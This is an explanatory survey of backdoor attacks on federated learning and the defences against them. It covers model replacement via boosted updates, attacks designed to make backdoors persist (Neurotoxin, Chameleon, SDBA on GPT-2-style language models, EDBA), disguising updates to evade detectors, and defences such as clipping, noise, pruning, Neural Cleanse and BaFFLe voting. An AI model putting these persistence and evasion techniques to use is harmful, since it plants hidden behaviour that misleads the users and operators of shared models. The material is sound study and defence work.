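# Detecting and removing backdoors in the aggregated model of federated learning

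## What is a backdoor in federated learning, and why look for it in the aggregated model?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with the many parties who hold it. McMahan, Moore and colleagues proposed it with phones in mind in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). A keyboard that predicts the next word learns best from what people actually type, which includes passwords and private messages. In their method, the text stays on the phone, which trains a copy of the model on it and sends back only the change in the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The phones are the *clients*, the machine that coordinates them is the *server*, and the model they share is the *global model*.

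Because the server has no access to the clients' data, it cannot check what a client trained on. A malicious client can therefore plant a *backdoor*, hidden behaviour that makes the model give the attacker's chosen output on certain inputs and behave normally on the rest. Many defences check each client's contribution before the server uses it. Others instead examine or repair the resulting global model, because of how a training round runs and how little of it the server can observe.

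### One round of training

At the start of round $t$ the server holds a global model with parameters $w_t$. It picks a random subset of clients, $S_t$, and sends each of them the model. Client $k$ trains this copy on its own $n_k$ examples, usually for a few passes, by stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly nudges the parameters in the direction that lowers the error on a small batch of examples. The client then subtracts the model it received from the model it now has and sends the difference, its *update* $\Delta_t^k$, to the server. The server averages the updates, giving more weight to clients with more examples, and adds the average to the old model. In the notation of Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, the new global model is

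$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \eta\,\frac{\sum_{k\in S_t} n_k\,\Delta_t^k}{\sum_{k\in S_t} n_k}$$

The server's learning rate, $\eta$, sets how far the global model moves in one round. If $\eta$ is 1, the new global model is the weighted average of the clients' models, a rule that McMahan and colleagues named Federated Averaging, or FedAvg. Sun and colleagues suggest that a phone deployment might have ten million clients or more, with 100 to 1,000 of them taking part in any one round.

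### Triggers, and how researchers measure success

A backdoor's *trigger* is the input pattern or feature that activates it. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a street-sign classifier that classified a stop sign as a speed limit sign whenever it had a special sticker on it. The sticker is the physical version of a *pixel trigger*, a fixed pattern that the attacker adds to the image. To plant a backdoor with a pixel trigger, the attacker stamps the pattern on some training images, changes their labels to the target class, and trains the model on these together with untouched images. Without the untouched images, the model might misclassify everything.

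An attacker can also choose a trigger that occurs naturally in the scene, which is called a *semantic backdoor*. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) searched CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, and found 12 pictures of cars with a vertically striped wall behind them. They trained a model to classify such cars as birds. Nobody has to tamper with the picture at test time, because an ordinary photograph of a car in front of such a wall triggers the backdoor.

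Two numbers describe the outcome of an attack. The *attack success rate* (ASR) is the share of backdoor inputs that receive the attacker's label, and *clean accuracy* is the share of ordinary test inputs that the model classifies correctly. The attacker wants both to be high. An ASR can look more exact than it is. Bagdasaryan and colleagues, for example, tested each of their image backdoors on 1,000 images made by rotating and cropping just three held-out photographs. *BaFFLe* (Andreina, Marson and colleagues, 2020) points out that a defender cannot compute the ASR at all, because only the attacker knows which inputs to test. The server can monitor clean accuracy if it has test data, but a well-made backdoor does not change it.

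### Model replacement

A client that only trains on poisoned images usually has little effect on the aggregated model, because averaging dilutes its update. Bagdasaryan and colleagues introduced an attack called *model replacement*, in which the client scales up its update to offset the averaging.

Take a model with a single parameter and a round with ten clients, all with equally many examples, and set $\eta$ to 1. The global value is 0. The attacker has trained a backdoored model in which the value is 1 and wants the global model to end up there. Assume that the other nine updates cancel out, some pulling up and some down. If the attacker reports its true change, 1, the average is 0.1 and the backdoor all but vanishes. So it sends 10. The server computes (10 + 0)/10 = 1, and the global model is now the attacker's model. In a real network the attacker does the same to every parameter at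 once, multiplying its whole update by a boost factor

$$\beta = \frac{\sum_{k\in S_t} n_k}{\eta\, n_{\text{attacker}}}$$

which comes to 10 in the example. Bagdasaryan and colleagues use a factor of 100 in a setting that also has ten clients per round. Their averaging formula divides by all 100 clients in the system instead of the ten selected, so each update counts for less and the attacker has to shout louder to compensate.

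In their CIFAR-10 experiments, one poisoned round immediately raised the attack success rate to almost 100% without reducing clean accuracy, while plain data poisoning failed to plant the backdoor in a single round. When the attacker could take part repeatedly, controlling 1% of the clients worked as well as data poisoning with 20%. The success rate declined gradually after the single attack, but how far defenders can rely on this decline is a separate question. Deployed federated models also keep training after they converge, so a compromised client can wait until it is selected.

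In practice, the honest updates do not always cancel out. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2020) found this in their experiments for *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, and they tuned the boost factor by hand between 1 and the number of clients. If each of the nine honest clients in the example sent an update of −0.1, the result would be 0.91 instead of 1, which is probably still close enough for the attacker.

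Sun and colleagues raise a more serious objection. In the semantic-backdoor experiments on CIFAR-10, only the attacker held images with the backdoor feature, so honest clients had no data that would correct the mistake. Sun and colleagues gave honest clients correctly labelled examples of the targeted inputs, using digits from 3,383 writers, and the attack weakened once fewer than 1% of the clients were compromised. They also tried *norm clipping*, in which the server shrinks any update whose overall size exceeds a limit. A limit of 3 largely stopped the attack with almost no loss of clean accuracy, even with an attacker in every round. In most rounds, nine in ten honest updates were below 2, so the limit had little effect on honest clients.

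That is good evidence that clipping can stop an attacker who crudely boosts their update, but clipping works only if someone measures each update and enforces the limit.

### Why the server cannot simply inspect the updates

A client's update reveals less than the data behind it, but it can still reveal a good deal. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a keyboard model in which some parameters each belong to a single word. Those parameters change only if the word occurs in the client's text, so a server that reads the update can list the words the user recently typed. The server needs only sums to compute the average, however, and *secure aggregation* is a cryptographic protocol that gives it the sum of the updates and nothing else.

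In the basic form of secure aggregation, each pair of clients agrees on a random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. If two clients hold 3 and 5 and agree on 40, one sends 43 and the other sends −35. Neither number reveals the client's value on its own, but they add up to 8. The full protocol does this for every parameter and every pair of clients, and it can still recover the sum if up to a third of the clients drop out.

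In the model-replacement example, the boosted update would stand out in a list of the ten updates, but under secure aggregation the server sees only their total, 10. It can't tell whether one client sent 10 and the other nine cancelled out, or all ten sent 1. The server also can't clip individual updates it can't see. Sun and colleagues note that clients could prove cryptographically that their updates are within the clipping limit, but in 2019 doing this efficiently was still a research problem. *SAFELearning* (2021) is an attempt to make backdoors detectable under secure aggregation, and it starts from the observation that encryption lets an attacker submit any parameters.

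Even if the server could see the updates, it would face the second obstacle, *non-IID data* (IID means "independent and identically distributed"). The clients' datasets differ in distribution because, for example, one person photographs dogs and another photographs cars. Honest updates therefore differ from one another, and some look suspicious. Bagdasaryan and colleagues ran 100 rounds with a global model that was already 91% accurate, and 28 of the 100 clients submitted a model with 10% accuracy at least once. In a ten-class task, that is no better than random guessing. A filter that rejected every such model would discard much of what the global model needs to learn.

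Researchers usually create these differences artificially with a Dirichlet split, which *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification* (Hsu, Qi and Brown, 2019) describes. For each client, they draw a random mix of classes from a Dirichlet distribution and fill the client's dataset to match. A large concentration parameter α gives all clients nearly the same mix, while an α near 0 leaves each with a single class. Bagdasaryan and colleagues used an α of 0.9, and *Benchmark Evaluation of Federated Learning on Multi-organ Images* (2026) uses 0.5.

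The variation among honest clients' updates also makes malicious updates harder to detect. Bagdasaryan and colleagues added a penalty to the attacker's training objective for looking unusual to the detector, and the resulting updates passed several plausible tests. Replacing the average with something less sensitive to outliers can reduce accuracy. When they aggregated by the median, with no attacker present, the accuracy of their word predictor fell from 19.3% to 16.2%.

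### Where a defence can act

A defence can act on individual updates before the server averages them, on each new global model, or on the finished model after training. Secure aggregation prevents most defences that act on individual updates, but it does not hide the global model, which the server must hold in order to send it out. Another reason to examine the global model is that the backdoor has to be present there to do any harm, however well an attacker disguises its update.

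Defences that check each new global model mostly aim at *detection*. If a round looks poisoned, the server discards the new model and goes back to the previous one, as in BaFFLe, where clients test the new model on their own data and vote. This keeps a detected backdoor out of the model, but a false alarm wastes a round of honest clients' work, and an undetected backdoor stays in. Work on the finished model mostly aims at *removal*. Wu and colleagues, for instance, prune neurons with the clients' help after training. Removal does not require catching the attack as it happens, but it must change the model enough to destroy the backdoor without spoiling its ordinary behaviour, often without anyone knowing the trigger. With either approach, the server cannot tell from the sum of the clients' updates alone which client was responsible, so the attacker may well return in a later round.

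### Fine-pruning and Neural Cleanse

Researchers worked on repairing suspect models in centralised learning before they applied the idea to federated learning. Two methods from that earlier work recur throughout the federated literature. Both assume that the user received a complete model from an untrusted source.

*Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) starts from the observation that a backdoor tends to use *dormant* neurons, which hardly respond to ordinary inputs. The defender runs clean images through the model, records the average activation of each neuron in the last convolutional layer (the last layer that detects visual features), and deletes neurons one by one, starting with the least active. The first deletions have no effect, because those neurons respond to neither clean nor backdoored inputs. The next deletions remove the neurons that the backdoor uses, so the attack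 success rate (ASR) collapses while clean accuracy holds. Further deletions begin to reduce clean accuracy. The defender cannot measure the ASR, and so stops when clean accuracy has fallen by a preset amount.

With the limit at about four percentage points, pruning alone cut the ASR from 99% to 0% for a face recogniser, from 77% to 13% for a speech recogniser and from 98% to 35% for a traffic-sign detector. Liu and colleagues also built an attack that defeats pruning by placing the backdoor on the same neurons as ordinary behaviour. They therefore added *fine-tuning*, which is brief further training on clean labelled data. In the best cases, the combination, called fine-pruning, brought the ASR to 0% and lowered clean accuracy by 0.4%.

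*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) tries to recover the trigger. For each class, an optimisation procedure searches for the smallest patch of pixels that makes the model classify images from all the other classes as that one. In a clean model this patch is large, because it must change enough of a dog or ship image for the model to classify it as a bird. In a backdoored model the trigger alone is enough to get an image classified as the target class, so the patch for that class need be no larger than the trigger. If one class has a far smaller patch than the others, the defender treats that class as the attacker's target and the patch as an approximation of the trigger. According to *Watch Out! Simple Horizontal Class Backdoor Can Trivially Evade Defense* (2023), the defender then removes the backdoor by stamping the patch on held-out images, keeping their true labels, and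 retraining the model on them.

According to *Pick your Poison* (2023), the search can get stuck in a poor solution and miss the patch triggers it was built to find. A survey, *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020), reports that it works less well on larger triggers, and that removal is less effective when the recovered patch differs from the real one. Bagdasaryan and colleagues object that the search applies only to pixel triggers in image classifiers with a limited number of classes. Their own backdoors fall outside those limits, since one is triggered by a striped wall rather than a small patch and another is in a word predictor that chooses among 50,000 words.

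Both methods also need clean data held by the defender. Fine-pruning uses clean inputs to identify dormant neurons. If the trigger appeared in enough of those inputs, the backdoor neurons would be active and would not be pruned. Fine-pruning also needs labels to decide when to stop pruning and to fine-tune afterwards. Neural Cleanse needs correctly labelled images to search for the patch and to retrain the model. A user who has bought a model can keep a labelled test set. A federated server often has none, or one too small to represent the clients' data, and its operator chose federated learning to avoid collecting data. The clients hold plenty of labelled data, but as Wu and colleagues stress, nobody can guarantee that it is clean, because the attacker is one of the clients.

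## Does a backdoor fade once the attacker leaves?

Many backdoors disappear without any repair to the global model, which would require clean data or the clients' time. Honest clients keep training the model after the attacker leaves, and their updates gradually overwrite what the attacker planted. This can take from about a dozen rounds to more than a thousand, and since 2022 several research groups have designed attacks specifically to make backdoors last longer.

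### The first measurements

Bagdasaryan and colleagues measured how backdoors fade in 2018. After five ordinary rounds, they had one malicious client submit one update, then followed the global model through another 95 rounds of honest training. They tested three semantic backdoors in a CIFAR-10 classifier and several in a next-word predictor. The predictor's clients were 83,293 Reddit users, 100 of whom trained in each round. In both tasks, the attack success rate (ASR) jumped and then fell, but some backdoors lasted much longer than others.

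The striped-wall backdoor, for example, faded more slowly than one that made the classifier label green cars as birds. Bagdasaryan and colleagues suspect that green cars look more like the honest clients' own images, so honest updates overwrite that backdoor sooner. In the word predictor, the attacker teaches the model to complete a chosen sentence with a chosen word. These backdoors faded faster if the sentence was common ("like driving") or the final word was rare ("Jeep"). A common sentence probably appears in honest clients' text with other endings, and each occurrence trains the model away from the attacker's word. Even the fairly poor "like driving Jeep" backdoor worked for more than 20 rounds.

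The image classifier's attack success rate (ASR) dropped soon after the attack and then rose again, although no attacker was taking part. Bagdasaryan and colleagues attribute this to the attacker's low learning rate, which keeps the malicious model close to the current global model. Most nearby models don't contain the backdoor, so when honest clients train at a higher rate, they soon move the global model out of the small region where the backdoor works. But the attack has also shifted the model towards other solutions that contain the backdoor, and later training often reaches one of them.

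The word predictor showed no such dip. Word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent individual words, make up 94% of its weights, and a client changes only the embeddings of words in its own text. If the trigger sentence is rare, honest clients hardly ever change the weights the backdoor depends on.

### Why honest training overwrites a backdoor

*Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda and colleagues, 2022) uses a small example to explain that observation in general terms. Suppose the backdoored model differs from the ordinary global model in a single weight, which the attacker has raised. After the attacker leaves, honest clients continue to adjust this weight. If the ordinary task uses it, an update in any round may lower it again and erase the backdoor. The chance that the backdoor has survived therefore falls with every round.

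A backdoor lasts longer in weights that honest clients seldom change. Suppose each round has a probability $p$ of erasing the backdoor, so the chance that it survives $n$ rounds is $(1-p)^n$. With invented values of $p$ = 5% for a weight that honest clients often change and $p$ = 1% for one they seldom change, this chance falls below one half after 14 rounds and 69 rounds, respectively. In a real network, the backdoor erodes gradually across millions of weights, but the attacker still has an incentive to use the weights that honest clients seldom change. There are many such weights, because a small share of the weights usually accounts for most of an honest update.

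Dai and Li (2023), in *Chameleon*, look at the images instead of the weights. They planted the striped-wall backdoor in a CIFAR-10 model at round 3,000 and then removed particular kinds of images from the honest clients' data. Removing ordinary cars made the backdoor last much longer. An ordinary car looks a lot like a car in front of a striped wall, so training on correctly labelled cars pushes the model back towards classifying both as "car". Dai and Li call such images *interferers*. Removing birds, the attacker's target class, made the backdoor fade sooner, because honest bird photographs, which they call *facilitators*, reinforce the features that the model associates with the attacker's label. Removing any other class made little difference.

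This is better evidence than the comparison between green cars and striped walls, because Dai and Li changed the honest data while keeping the backdoor the same. It also fits the explanation that honest clients who train on cars change the weights used to recognise cars, which weakens a backdoor that depends on those weights.

Dai and Li expect every backdoor to disappear eventually, however strong the attacker, because of *catastrophic forgetting*, a neural network's tendency to lose a skill once it stops seeing the relevant examples. That may be true, but a deployed model may not have long enough for it to happen.

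### How to measure a backdoor's lifespan

Dai and Li define the *lifespan* of a backdoor relative to a threshold $\gamma$, usually an ASR of 50%. If the attacker's last round is $t_0$, the lifespan is

$$L(\gamma) = \max\{t : \mathrm{ASR}(t) > \gamma\} - t_0$$

In words, it is the number of rounds from the end of the attack to the last round in which the ASR exceeds the threshold. Take an invented attack that ends in round 100, after which the ASR develops as follows:

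| Round | 101 | 102 | 103 | 104 | 105 | 106 | 107 | 108 | 109 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR | 90% | 60% | 30% | 20% | 40% | 70% | 60% | 40% | 30% |

The last round above 50% is 107, so the lifespan is 7, even though the ASR was below the threshold for three of those seven rounds. In their text, Zhang and colleagues describe lifespan as the first round in which the ASR drops below the threshold, which would give 3. Their printed formula, however, takes a maximum, as Dai and Li's does. The difference is small for a curve that falls steadily but could be large for one that dips and recovers, like those of Bagdasaryan and colleagues.

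A backdoor's lifespan also doesn't measure how far its ASR was above the threshold. If the ASR is still above the threshold when the experiment stops, the measured lifespan is only a lower bound.

### Backdoors designed to last

The attack in *Neurotoxin* keeps the backdoor out of the weights that honest clients change most. The attacker estimates which weights these are from the global model's most recent change. Zhang and colleagues compared this attack with a standard one on a next-word predictor for Reddit text, using norm clipping throughout. The standard backdoor's attack success rate fell below 50% after 11 rounds and to zero after 24. Neurotoxin's stayed above 50% for 67 rounds and above zero for more than 170.

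Neurotoxin helps most when honest clients interfere most with the backdoor. It extended the backdoor's lifespan from 78 to 123 rounds with a trigger of three common words, and from 32 to 122 rounds with a trigger of one. If the attacker rules out too many weights, however, the remaining ones cannot hold the backdoor well, and its lifespan shrinks again.

In *SDBA*, Choe, Park and colleagues (2025) apply the same idea to particular layers of language models. In an LSTM, an older type of language model that reads text one word at a time, they found that the layer that processes the incoming word was critical for planting a backdoor, but the backdoor there weakened over time. Also planting it in the layer that carries context from earlier words made it last longer. Avoiding frequently changed weights helped in the layer for incoming words but hurt in the layer for context, so a weight's stability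 is evidently only part of its usefulness to an attacker. They report that SDBA outlasts Neurotoxin, with its strongest results in transformer models such as GPT-2.

*PerDoor* (Alam, Sarkar and Maniatakos, 2022) is harder to interpret because it uses a different kind of trigger as well as choosing which weights to change. It chooses weights that have changed little over earlier rounds and contribute little to clean accuracy. For each image, it also computes an *adversarial perturbation*, a pattern of small changes that pushes the image towards the wrong class in the current model. Such patterns can fool models that nobody has attacked. In the paper's experiments, these triggers persisted reasonably well even when the attacker did not restrict which weights changed. *PerDoor* attributes this to the patterns' ability to transfer between models. The comparison attack used a fixed cross in the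 corner of the image, so some of PerDoor's advantage probably comes from the trigger. Testing the same images on a model without a backdoor would separate the trigger's effect from the backdoor's.

Chameleon uses the honest clients' own data to help the backdoor last. During training, the attacker moves the model's internal representation of the backdoored images towards the target class and away from their true class. Honest clients' photographs of birds, the target class, then help maintain the backdoor, and their photographs of cars, the true class, weaken it less. For a backdoor triggered by racing stripes on CIFAR-10 cars, Dai and Li report a lifespan of 264 rounds, against 70 for the best of three earlier attacks. They think this backdoor did worse than the striped-wall one because racing stripes vary more in colour and position, which makes them harder to learn as a single feature.

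How long a backdoor lasts also depends on the network's architecture. When Dai and Li replaced an 18-layer network with a 34-layer one, the striped-wall backdoor stayed above 40% for 13 rounds instead of 215 with the standard attack, 7 instead of 221 with Neurotoxin, and 567 instead of 1,120 with Chameleon. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, Neurotoxin's backdoor lasted 112 rounds, less than the standard attack's 133. Using quiet weights apparently does not guarantee a durable backdoor outside the tasks in which Zhang and colleagues found them useful.

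*Beyond Traditional Threats* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes FCBA, an attack that spreads the trigger over many clients. It builds on an earlier attack, DBA, in which four malicious clients each train on one quarter of a pixel trigger and the attacker shows the model the whole trigger only later. FCBA gives each malicious client a different combination of one, two or three quarters, so it needs 4 + 6 + 4 = 14 malicious clients. Liu and colleagues argue that the model learns a more complete pattern this way, including how the parts relate to one another, and that honest updates therefore take longer to dilute it. As evidence, they show that the model's representations of clean and backdoored images stay further apart after FCBA than after DBA.

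EDBA, the most recent of these attacks, tries to completely separate the backdoor from the ordinary task. In *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) adapt the trigger during training to make the model's outputs with and without it as different as possible. They reason that if the two tasks have little in common, improving one should hardly disturb the other. The trigger is again a pattern computed from the model, so the control that PerDoor needs would also be informative here.

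To test durability, Wang and colleagues let malicious clients take part in the first 400 rounds on non-IID CIFAR-10 data and then removed them. The server used FLAME, a defence that groups the clients' updates to find outliers, clips them and adds noise. EDBA's ASR remained high, and they describe it as stable for over 1,000 rounds, while Neurotoxin's declined gradually. They also compared EDBA with a simple fixed-trigger attack, but that attack may have had little success to lose, because its ASR under FLAME was only 9% in their main comparison of defences, about what chance would produce with ten classes.

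The main results are as follows.

| Attack | Tested by | Data | Rounds with an attacker | After the attacker left | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurotoxin | Zhang and colleagues | Reddit, one-word trigger | 80 | Above 50% for 122 rounds | Standard attack: 32 rounds |
| PerDoor | Alam and colleagues | CIFAR-10, IID | 1 | Average ASR over 5,000 rounds 10.5 times as high | Standard single-round attack |
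| Chameleon | Dai and Li | CIFAR-10, striped wall | 230 | Above 50% until round 1,106 | Best earlier attack: 283 |
| Chameleon | Dai and Li | CIFAR-100, bicycle on a black background | 150 | Above 50% until round 661 | Best earlier attack: 229 |
| FCBA | Liu and colleagues | MNIST, handwritten digits | 14 | ASR of 99.52% after 120 rounds | DBA: 64.64% |
| FCBA | Liu and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 14 | ASR of 79.52% after 120 rounds | DBA: 70.72% |
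| FCBA | Liu and colleagues | GTSRB, traffic signs | 14 | ASR of 57.78% after 120 rounds | DBA: 0.95% |
| EDBA | Wang and colleagues | CIFAR-10, non-IID | Up to 400 | High and stable, with no figure stated | Neurotoxin: gradual decline |

The comparisons within each row show fairly consistently that an attacker who plans for persistence can make a backdoor much more persistent. The CIFAR results, where backdoors lasted several hundred rounds, suggest that waiting for a backdoor to fade is a poor defense. The rows can't be ranked against each other, however, because they measure different things and the attackers had anywhere from one round to 400 to plant the backdoor. PerDoor's figure of 10.5 compares average success rates, not lifespans, and FCBA's numbers were measured at round 120, so they don't show how long the backdoor lasted.

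### Can a defender speed up the fading?

The simplest way to remove a backdoor is to continue training with trusted clients only. Zhang and colleagues say a few more passes of training are enough to erase backdoors left by older attacks. Newer attacks are designed to survive this, so a defender may have to alter the weights that honest training doesn't change.

Random noise makes a backdoor fade sooner after the attacker leaves. Zhang and colleagues had the server add noise to the averaged update, at a level low enough to leave clean accuracy intact. The standard backdoor then lasted 13 rounds instead of 17, and Neurotoxin's lasted 41 instead of 70. Neurotoxin lost proportionally more because honest updates had barely changed the weights it uses. Honest updates already change the standard backdoor's weights in every round, so a little noise makes less difference to them. Neurotoxin's backdoor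 still lasted about three times as long as the standard one.

A defence aimed more directly at Neurotoxin applies only the largest changes to the model and discards the rest. This should exclude the small changes on which the attack depends, made to weights that honest clients barely update. The defence weakened Neurotoxin on the Reddit task but did not stop it.

Dai and Li tested several defences against Chameleon on CIFAR-100. With norm clipping alone, the backdoor's lifespan was 661 rounds. Adding weak noise reduced it to 150 rounds and FLAME reduced it to 102. Krum, which selects an update that lies close to its neighbours, reduced it to 72, but even 72 rounds is a long time for a backdoor to keep working. FLAME and Krum also have to compare individual clients' updates, which ordinary secure aggregation prevents, whereas the server can still add noise to the average.

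More noise would presumably shorten the backdoor's lifespan further, but it can also harm the model's normal performance. When Liu and colleagues increased the noise against FCBA, clean accuracy fell along with the ASR. In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' earlier tests on a word predictor, the combinations of clipping and noise that stopped the attack also made the model much worse at its ordinary task.

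*FL-WBC* (2021) and *LeadFL* (2023) move this kind of defence to the clients, who perturb their local training to erase the lingering effects of an earlier attack. This suits secure aggregation because each honest client's contribution to the sum already includes the perturbation and the server does not have to inspect anything. A malicious client can ignore the instruction, so the method relies on honest clients outweighing the attacker, which is most plausible after the attacker has left or when it is rarely selected.

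### What decides how long a backdoor lasts

A backdoor tends to last longer if it is planted later in training. Bagdasaryan and colleagues planted the same backdoor in their word predictor at different points in a 10,000-round run. It soon disappeared when planted in the very early rounds, but tended to stay for a long time when planted after round 1,000. Early in training, all clients' data moves the model toward the same common patterns, so their updates point in similar directions and add up to large changes that can overwrite a backdoor. Later updates mostly reflect the peculiarities of each client's data, and much of this cancels out in the average.

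Backdoors inserted late in training also lasted longer in other experiments. Alam and colleagues found that PerDoor lasted longer when they attacked a model that was close to stable than when its performance still fluctuated. For FCBA, Liu and colleagues waited until round 314 on CIFAR-10 and round 154 on the traffic signs, because earlier attacks had been less successful and less durable. Defenders can therefore rely less on fading once a model has matured, which is when it is most likely to be in use.

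A high learning rate among honest clients moves the model away from the attacker's solution faster. The attacker can avoid the initial dip by also using a higher rate, but its update then differs more from the global model, which may make it easier to detect. Too high a rate can also backfire. According to Bagdasaryan and colleagues, another early attack boosted the learning rate on backdoor examples, which caused so much forgetting that the attacker had to take part in every round.

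The overlap between the attacker's images and the honest clients' data clearly matters, but the usual measure of how much clients' data differ does not capture it well. Dai and Li varied the Dirichlet parameter α, which is lower for more uneven data. At α values of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, Chameleon's lifespan was 661, 261 and 393 rounds, and Neurotoxin's was 112, 230 and 214. Neither rose or fell steadily with α. Since α describes how the classes are spread over all the clients, it doesn't measure whether the clients selected after an attack hold images that would correct that backdoor. A defender who does not know the trigger can't check this either.

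Finally, a longer attack leaves a more durable backdoor, which complicates some of the comparisons above. In a control experiment, Liu and colleagues had DBA's four malicious clients spread the same number of altered pixels over 14 rounds instead of four. The backdoor lasted longer, although the trigger pieces were the same. Dividing the work among 14 clients had no clear additional effect. FCBA still did better than the 14-round DBA, so the combined triggers seem to help, but part of FCBA's advantage over the original DBA comes from attacking in more rounds.

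The same caution applies to EDBA. Wang and colleagues conclude that even brief participation by an attacker can cause long-term damage, but their attackers could take part in 400 rounds. It is an open question whether EDBA would last nearly as long after a single poisoned round. An attack that lasts hundreds of rounds also gives the clients hundreds of chances to notice something wrong with the model they receive.

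## Can clients detect a poisoned round from their own data?

In BaFFLe (Andreina et al.), clients vote on each new global model after testing it on their own labelled data. The voters don't know the trigger, and most will have no image that contains it, but they can notice new errors on ordinary images. For example, a model that has just learned to label cars in front of striped walls as birds will probably also mislabel a few ordinary cars. BaFFLe relies on the attacker being unable to fully hide such errors. Federated learning hides each client's data from the server and from other clients, so an attacker can train the model to avoid these mistakes on its own images but does not have the other clients' images.

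### How a round of voting works

BaFFLe adds a vote to each round of ordinary federated training:

1. The server combines the clients' updates into a new model, $w_{t+1}$.
2. It picks $n$ validating clients at random and sends each of them the new model, together with a history of the last $\ell+1$ models that passed earlier votes.
3. Each validating client tests the new model on its own data and returns a single bit, 1 for "poisoned" or 0 for "clean".
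4. If at least $q$ clients return a 1, the server discards the new model and starts the next round from $w_t$. Otherwise it keeps the new model and adds it to the history.

The number $q$ is the *quorum*. The main experiments used ten validators and a quorum of five. A client that does not answer can count as a vote for "clean", so clients that drop out don't delay training, but they make the quorum harder to reach.

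Each rejection also discards the honest clients' work, a loss that Andreina and colleagues knowingly accept for the sake of safety. If one client in ten is malicious and submits a poisoned update whenever the server selects it, about 65% of rounds with ten contributors would contain at least one poisoned update. A perfect detector would reject all of those rounds.

### What each client measures

A client first computes two error rates for every class. The *source-focused error* for cars is the share of the client's images that show a car but that the model labels as something else. The *target-focused error* for cars is the share of its images that the model wrongly labels as cars. The client then subtracts the new model's error rates from the previous model's. For each class $y$ this gives two changes:

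$$v^{\text{src}}_y = e^{\text{src}}_y(w_t) - e^{\text{src}}_y(w_{t+1})$$

$$v^{\text{tgt}}_y = e^{\text{tgt}}_y(w_t) - e^{\text{tgt}}_y(w_{t+1})$$

A negative change means that the new model makes more mistakes. With ten classes, as in CIFAR-10, the client ends up with 20 numbers.

Take an invented client with 100 test images in three classes. The two models make the following mistakes:

| True class | Images | Previous model | New model |
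|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 40 | 1 labelled bird, 3 ship | 6 labelled bird, 1 ship |
| Bird | 30 | 1 labelled car, 2 ship | 0 labelled car, 1 ship |
| Ship | 30 | 2 labelled car, 1 bird | 1 labelled car, 1 bird |

Both models get 90 of the 100 images right, so clean accuracy doesn't reveal the attack, but the errors are distributed differently. The source-focused error for cars has risen from 4% to 7%, a difference (old minus new) of −3 percentage points. The target-focused error for birds has risen from 2% to 7%, a difference of −5, because the new model labels six cars and one ship as birds. An attack that makes the model label cars as birds should change the errors in this way, and the client can detect the change without any pictures of a striped wall.

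In another version of the paper, the source-focused error is the number of misclassified images in a class divided by the client's images in that class, instead of by all the client's images. This matters when clients' data is non-IID, because the per-class error is noisy for classes that a client has few images of. If a client had only five bird images, one extra mistake on a bird would raise its error for that class by 20 percentage points.

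### When a change counts as suspicious

How much change is normal from round to round depends on the client's data and on how far training has progressed. The client therefore also computes the changes between successive models in the history. It treats each list of changes as a point, with six dimensions in the three-class example, and checks whether the newest point lies unusually far from the earlier ones.

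For this check the client uses the Local Outlier Factor (LOF), which Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues introduced in *LOF* (2000) to give each point a degree of being an outlier instead of a yes-or-no label. LOF looks at the $k$ nearest neighbours of a point and compares how crowded things are around them with how crowded they are around the point itself:

$$\mathrm{LOF}_k(x) = \frac{\text{average density around the } k \text{ nearest neighbours of } x}{\text{density around } x}$$

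Density here is roughly one divided by the average distance to the nearest neighbours. A point in the middle of a cluster scores about 1, and a point much farther from its neighbours than they are from theirs scores well above 1. Because each point is compared only with its neighbours, a jump that would look tiny early in training, when the model is changing a lot, can stand out once the changes become small.

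Suppose the client in the example has seen four earlier changes. In one round nothing changed, and in each of the others the model stopped making one particular mistake. With $k$ = 2, the scores are as follows (all changes in percentage points):

| Round | Cars missed | Birds missed | Ships missed | Wrongly "car" | Wrongly "bird" | Wrongly "ship" | LOF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.11 |
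| Earlier 2 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 | 0 | 0.97 |
| Earlier 3 | 0 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 | 0.97 |
| Earlier 4 | 0 | 0 | +1 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0.97 |
| New | −3 | +2 | +1 | +2 | −5 | +3 | 3.76 |

The new point is an obvious outlier. To turn the score into a vote, the client averages the scores of the most recent accepted changes and votes "poisoned" if the new score is higher than that average. BaFFLe sets $k$ to half the history length $\ell$ and averages the scores from the most recent quarter of the history. With a history length of 20, each score depends on ten neighbours and the threshold is the mean of five scores. In the small example, the new score exceeds 1.00, the mean of all four earlier scores, so the client votes "poisoned".

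This threshold is easy to exceed. The first earlier round scored 1.11, which is above the mean, although nothing unusual happened in it. Individual clients must therefore flag clean rounds fairly often, and BaFFLe relies on the quorum to filter out their false alarms. The test also ignores direction, so a round that sharply improves accuracy on one class can look as suspicious as one that reduces it.

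A poisoned model that gets through also affects later thresholds, because its score enters the average. Four scores of 1 and one of 3.76 have a mean of 1.55, so until the 3.76 drops out, the next poisoned model can score higher without exceeding the threshold. More importantly, the client measures only changes between successive models, so it can't be expected to detect a backdoor that was already in every model of the history.

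The published pseudocode for the test computes the changes for the new model but then mistakenly compares the last accepted model's score with the threshold. Clients following it literally would vote without judging the new model. The accompanying text makes the intended comparison clear.

### How many votes should it take?

Malicious clients vote too, and they can vote "poisoned" on clean rounds to stop training or "clean" on poisoned rounds to protect a backdoor. If $m$ of the $n$ voters are malicious, the quorum must be higher than $m$, or they could reject any round on their own. It must also be no higher than $n-m$, or the honest clients could not reach it without them. With ten voters, three of them malicious, any quorum from four to seven works as long as every honest client judges correctly.

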